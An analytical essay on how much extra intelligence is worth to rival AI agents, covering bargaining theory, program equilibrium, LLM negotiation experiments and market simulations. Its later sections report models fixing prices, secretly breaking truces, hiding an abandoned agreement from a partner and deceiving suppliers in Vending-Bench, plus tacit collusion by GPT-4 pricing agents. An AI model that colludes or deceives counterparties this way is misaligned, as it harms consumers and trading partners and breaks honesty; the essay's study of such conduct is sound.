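Rivals who fight over something usually destroy part of it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that there should therefore be some settlement both sides prefer, since they could share what the fight would have destroyed. This leads to the cooperation objection to the argument from rivalry: if two capable agents settle, there is no fight for the slightly better one to win. Unlike chess and Go, many dealings can also benefit both sides, and they happen repeatedly, so an agent that cheats today may be worse off later.

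### What strength is worth in a settlement

Suppose two rivals want a prize worth 100, and a fight would destroy 20 of it. A side with a chance p of winning can expect 80p from the fight, and its rival can expect 80(1 − p). These amounts are their threat points, or what each side would get if bargaining failed. They add up to 80, so a settlement saves 20. If the rivals split that saving equally, the first side gets

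80p + 10

A settlement leaves both sides better off than a fight, but it adds the same 10 whatever p is. Each percentage point of p is therefore still worth 0.8, so the reward for being stronger is the same as in a fight.

| Chance of winning | Fight | Split the saving equally | Split the whole prize equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| 60% | 48 | 58 | 50 |
| 70% | 56 | 66 | 50 (it would rather fight) |

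Rivals who settle this way still have a reason to arm. In the ratio form with m = 1, where each unit of input reduces a side's payoff by 1, each side would use 20 units preparing for a fight that never happens and end up with 30 instead of 50. This peace uses up more resources than the one in Hirshleifer's model, where neither side finds it worthwhile to commit any.

An equal split of the whole prize would make extra strength worthless until a side's chance of winning passed 62.5%. Beyond that, the side would expect more than half the prize from a fight and would refuse the split. With m = 1, a side reaches that point when it has about 1.67 times its rival's input. Small improvements between equals would therefore bring no gain, though a large one might. If a fight would destroy at least half the prize, even a side certain to win would lose nothing by accepting the equal split.

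In *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (2002), Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos modelled two sides that can arm to improve their threat points, which are what each would get if bargaining failed. They found that the sides arm less under bargaining rules that give threat points less weight. In the example above, a rule halfway between the last two columns would cut the value of a percentage point to 0.4 and each side's spending to 10. But someone has to uphold such a rule, and a side that is about to become much stronger has little reason to.

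Settling also gives the two sides something new to compete for, the 20 that a fight would have destroyed. If the first side's share of that 20 is s, it gets 80p + 20s in total, and negotiating better may raise s. If a fight would destroy 90 instead, the first side gets 10p + 90s. So the more destructive a fight would be, the less fighting strength is worth and the more bargaining skill could be worth. Nuclear deterrence may make a military edge nearly useless and still leave a lot to gain from being the better negotiator.

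The terms also depend on how decisive a fight would be. With m = 1, a side with 10% more input than its rival has a 52.4% chance of winning and gets 51.9 in the settlement. If the side with more input always won, the same lead would get it 90. *Decisiveness, peace, and inequality in games of conflict* (Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues, 2017) compared a game in which the odds of winning depended on relative spending with one that the bigger spender always won. Players started with unequal resources and met repeatedly, so the researchers could measure how much they spent on conflict and how often they formed a lasting peace. In theory, decisiveness could raise or lower spending on conflict, since it spurs equals on but discourages a side that is clearly weaker.

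### Why rivals may fail to settle

Fearon's explanation of why wars happen anyway relies mainly on two problems. The first is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and it gains by exaggerating that strength. In the example, a settlement is possible only if the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to 125% or less. If both think they have a 70% chance, each demands at least 56, and together they demand more than there is to divide.

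AI agents might do better than governments here, for example by running trial contests before they negotiate. But proving an advantage can destroy it. An attacker that proves it has a zero-day shows the defender what to patch. Another problem is that some weaknesses are unknown even to developers. KataGo's developers couldn't have disclosed its weakness against ring attacks before anyone had found it.

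Bargaining also rewards appearing strong. If the rival overestimates p by one point, the settlement is worth 0.8 more, the same gain as if p were actually one point higher. Agents would then want intelligence partly to bluff and to detect bluffs.

Fearon's second problem is commitment. Suppose two sides are competing for an income of 100 a year, and a fight now would settle permanently who gets it but destroy 20 of it every year. Each side has an even chance of winning today, but everyone expects one of them to have an 80% chance from next year. The declining side can expect 40 a year from fighting now. If it settles, it gets 50 this year but only 26 in each later year, because the other side will use its new strength to renegotiate. Fighting now therefore gives the declining side more in total over two or more years.

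The rising side could offer a larger share now, but even if it gave up all of the first year's income, a declining side that looked six years ahead would still expect more from fighting (240) than from peace (230). A promise not to use the new strength, or not to acquire it, would help if the declining side could trust it. Rapid improvement in AI makes this problem worse, because a deal that suits today's balance of power could be out of date within months.

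### Programs that can read each other

Software has one advantage over governments in making promises, because a rival can read its code. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz worked out what this could achieve, using a game in which each player submits a program that takes the other's program as input and then chooses an action.

This can solve the earlier dilemma in which two equal rivals each considered paying 20 for an improvement in a contest for 1,000. A side that improves alone gains 3.8, but if both improve, each loses 20. Now suppose both submit this program:

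*If the other program's text is identical to this one, hold back. Otherwise, improve.*

Both sides hold back. If either submits anything else, its rival improves and the side that switched loses at least 20. Neither can therefore gain by switching, even though they meet only once and no court enforces the deal.

Requiring identical text is fragile, since one extra space would break the agreement. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barász, Christiano and colleagues instead used programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other will cooperate, so the two programs can be written differently. Nobody can yet do this with large neural networks, because reading a network's weights doesn't reveal how it will behave in every situation. Each side also has to check that the code it saw is the code that will run, and that its rival isn't training a better system elsewhere.

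Repetition can also help sustain a truce, without any code. If the two rivals faced the dilemma every year and had to buy the improvement again each time, a side that broke the truce would gain 3.8 once and then lose 20 a year. Each side would be better off keeping the truce as long as the chance of another round was above about 16%. This assumes that each side sees what the other has done before the next round, which is much harder with secret research than with posted prices.

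Commitment can also make intelligence less useful. In the original example, an equal rival will accept anything above 40 rather than fight. A program that can't accept less than 59 would therefore get 59 from a flexible opponent, however clever, as long as the program committed first and the opponent knew it had. The program itself would need very little intelligence. If both sides commit to 59, they fight and expect 40 each. This is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses. Miller and colleagues suggested that an AI might rewrite its own goals to gain this kind of advantage.

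### When a stronger model bargains with a weaker one

Experiments with language models have mostly tested bargaining skill and left fighting out. If the agents don't agree, there is simply no sale.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over the prices of cars, electronics and houses. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over 50 real products with five buyer budgets. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. They had up to 30 rounds to agree.

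To measure the disadvantage of having the weaker agent, the researchers compared mismatched pairs with two copies of DeepSeek-R1, one of the best negotiators in the test. They used 39 negotiations that every pair had completed.

| Buyer | Seller | Discount from retail price | Change in average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | (baseline) |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
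| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |

The stronger model got better terms in every mismatched pair, but having a weak agent hurt sellers much more than buyers. The table understates the sellers' losses because it gives only the change in price, and a seller who takes 14% less for a car still pays the same wholesale cost.

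Bargaining hard did not always bring the most profit. OpenAI's o3 got the best prices in both roles but closed relatively few deals. GPT-4.1 balanced price and volume better and made 13.3 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5.

Part of the gap came from simple mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B agreed to pay more than its budget in about 12% of cases, compared with 0.5% for DeepSeek-V3. Some buyers told the seller their budget when asked and then paid more than the retail price. An agent gains a lot when it stops making such mistakes, but it can make that gain only once, much as a chess engine benefits less from extra time after it has stopped making losing moves.

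Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real goods. In December 2025, Claude models interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then traded on their behalf with a budget of $100 each. The employees could not step in once trading began. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, everyone was represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model. In the other two, each person had an equal chance of getting Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model.

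In the mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Across all four runs, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so the better model was worth 12–13% of the price to either a seller or a buyer. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38 and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

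Anthropic calls this a pilot with a self-selected group, and it was testing its own products. It also notes that the price effects could be overstated if Opus agents picked better opportunities. But both experiments found effects in the same direction, and instructions seemed to matter much less than the model. Telling an agent to negotiate aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of sellers who did so.

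The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both parties, participants rated deals by Haiku at 4.06 and deals by Opus at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. So a better bargaining agent can be worth money even when people have no obvious reason to buy one.

### What a better agent is worth between equals

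DeepSeek-R1 is much more capable than GPT-3.5, and Opus is much more capable than Haiku, so it is harder to tell from these results how much a small advantage over a near-equal rival is worth.

Anthropic estimates that the price rises by $2.68 if only the seller switches from Haiku to Opus, then falls by $2.45 if the buyer switches too. The net change of 23 cents is well within the margin of error. Each person therefore gains about $2.50 per deal from using the better model, but nearly all of that gain disappears once the other person uses it too. If the better model costs more to run, this is the prisoner's dilemma again.

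More capable agents could still benefit everyone by finding trades that weaker agents miss, but the number of deals gives little sign of this. The all-Opus run that decided who got the goods had 186 deals, while the other three runs, two of which mixed Opus and Haiku, averaged about 199. So the extra deals that Opus users made in the mixed runs may have been deals that Haiku users would otherwise have made.

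Zhu and colleagues come somewhat closer to testing small differences in capability with the Qwen2.5 family, using six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Larger versions got better terms, both against each other and against DeepSeek-R1. For a buyer facing DeepSeek-R1, going from 7 billion to 14 billion parameters cut the overpayment from about 2% to 1%, and for a seller it cut the loss from 7.6% to 6.9%. Doubling the model's size was thus worth about 1% of the price, though the opponent was much stronger.

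A better test would give two copies of one model different amounts of thinking time and measure how the price changes, as chess testers measure changes in ratings. If more thinking eventually stopped moving the price, bargaining would have a limit like the draw in chess. A seller can't push the price above the most the buyer would pay, so in a single deal skill can win at most the gap between that price and the lowest the seller would accept.

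### Price agreements between vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI models run businesses, has a simulation in which rivals can also agree not to compete. In Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as possible from a vending machine. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can message each other.

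An Arena test in July 2026 put Claude Opus 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. According to Inc. Russia, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle, when a bottle cost $1.50 wholesale. The others agreed, and GPT-5.6 Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day Opus 5 matched the price. GPT-5.6 Sol then complained to the simulated management and asked for its rival to be punished.

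The agreement was so weak because a machine could profit by breaking it. Suppose the three machines sell 300 bottles a day between them and every customer buys the cheapest. At $2.15, each machine makes $65 a day. A machine that undercuts the others by a cent makes $192 that day. If the others match its price the next day, it makes $64 a day from then on, only $1 less than before. To make cheating unprofitable, the others would have to sell at cost for about two days. No court will enforce a price-fixing agreement, so the agents have to punish cheats themselves.

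In this market, a more capable agent gains by noticing a price change sooner or by hiding its own for longer. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 abandoned an agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't tell it for a week, while both of Kimi K3's rivals undercut it. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Opus 5 was also the most willing to collude, proposing or joining a price cartel in all six runs.

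Whether models collude seems to depend heavily on the model. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but colluded less than earlier models and made less money. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to start price collusion, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. None of the three models in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) colluded, although all three deceived their suppliers.

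GPT-6 Sol was the strongest of those three, and when tested alone it made more than any earlier model except GPT-6 Astra. Greater capability therefore doesn't reliably make a model more or less likely to collude. How developers train a model to behave probably matters more.

Without a cartel, the strongest model came out ahead, though everyone earned less than they had alone.

| Model | Average final balance alone | Average final balance in the Arena |
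|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

GPT-6 Sol won three of the four Arena games. Grok 4.7 made $1,302 more than Opus 5.5 when each worked alone, but finished $164 behind it in the Arena. With only four games, this reversal could easily be chance, but it could also mean that running a business well and handling rivals are somewhat different skills.

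These tests are simulations, and Inc. Russia notes that the models in the July test knew this. Andon Labs' researchers treat the results more as individual observations than as a reliable ranking. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the company, still thinks the results matter, because nobody has established that models distinguish a game from real business as people do.

### Pricing agents that never talk to each other

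Agents can also keep prices high without exchanging messages. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and was told to maximise its firm's long-run profit. The agents could not contact each other, and neither was told to cooperate or to punish price cuts.

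In 42 runs, the agents consistently arrived at prices above the competitive level. One version of the instructions included the point that lower prices usually increase sales, and the other repeated the emphasis on profit. The second version led to higher prices and total profits close to those of a monopolist who owned both firms.

Under the experiment's demand formula, with a unit cost of 1, competing firms would charge about 1.47 and make 22.3 each per period. If both charged the monopoly price of about 1.93, they would make 33.7 each. A firm that undercut a rival charging 1.93 could make about 41.2, a gain of 7.5, until the rival reacted. One period of ordinary competition would then cost it 11.4, more than it had gained. An agent that expects retaliation, even briefly, therefore earns more by keeping the monopoly price.

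The agents' written plans suggest that they did expect it. Fish and colleagues found 239 sentences that mentioned price wars, and 221 of them were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. These plans might only have described decisions the agents had made for other reasons, so the researchers rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and ran it again. The agent then set substantially higher prices.

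Experiments in other kinds of market have also found collusion. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents acting as firms chose how much of several products to supply, and they divided the products between them. In *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, three buyers and three sellers met for eight rounds and could send messages. All the models tested used the messages to agree on minimum prices.

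Successful collusion limits how much firms can gain from further intelligence. Two firms that already charge the monopoly price can't make more in total by pricing more cleverly, so together they face a fixed problem, as a single agent would. Some intelligence helps firms reach that price. Fish and colleagues cite a study by Han, Huffman and Liu in which human managers with higher cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while those with lower skills undercut their competitors and made less profit. But GPT-4 already came close to the monopoly profit. When Fish and colleagues repeated the test in February 2026 with the far more capable GPT-5.2, they again found prices above the competitive level.

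This limit applies only to what the agents collude about. In one version of the experiment, where one firm had a better product, both firms still set prices above the competitive level, but the firm with the better product charged more than the other and made more profit. Firms that have stopped competing on price would therefore still have a reason to use more intelligence in designing their products, unless they also agreed to stop competing on those.
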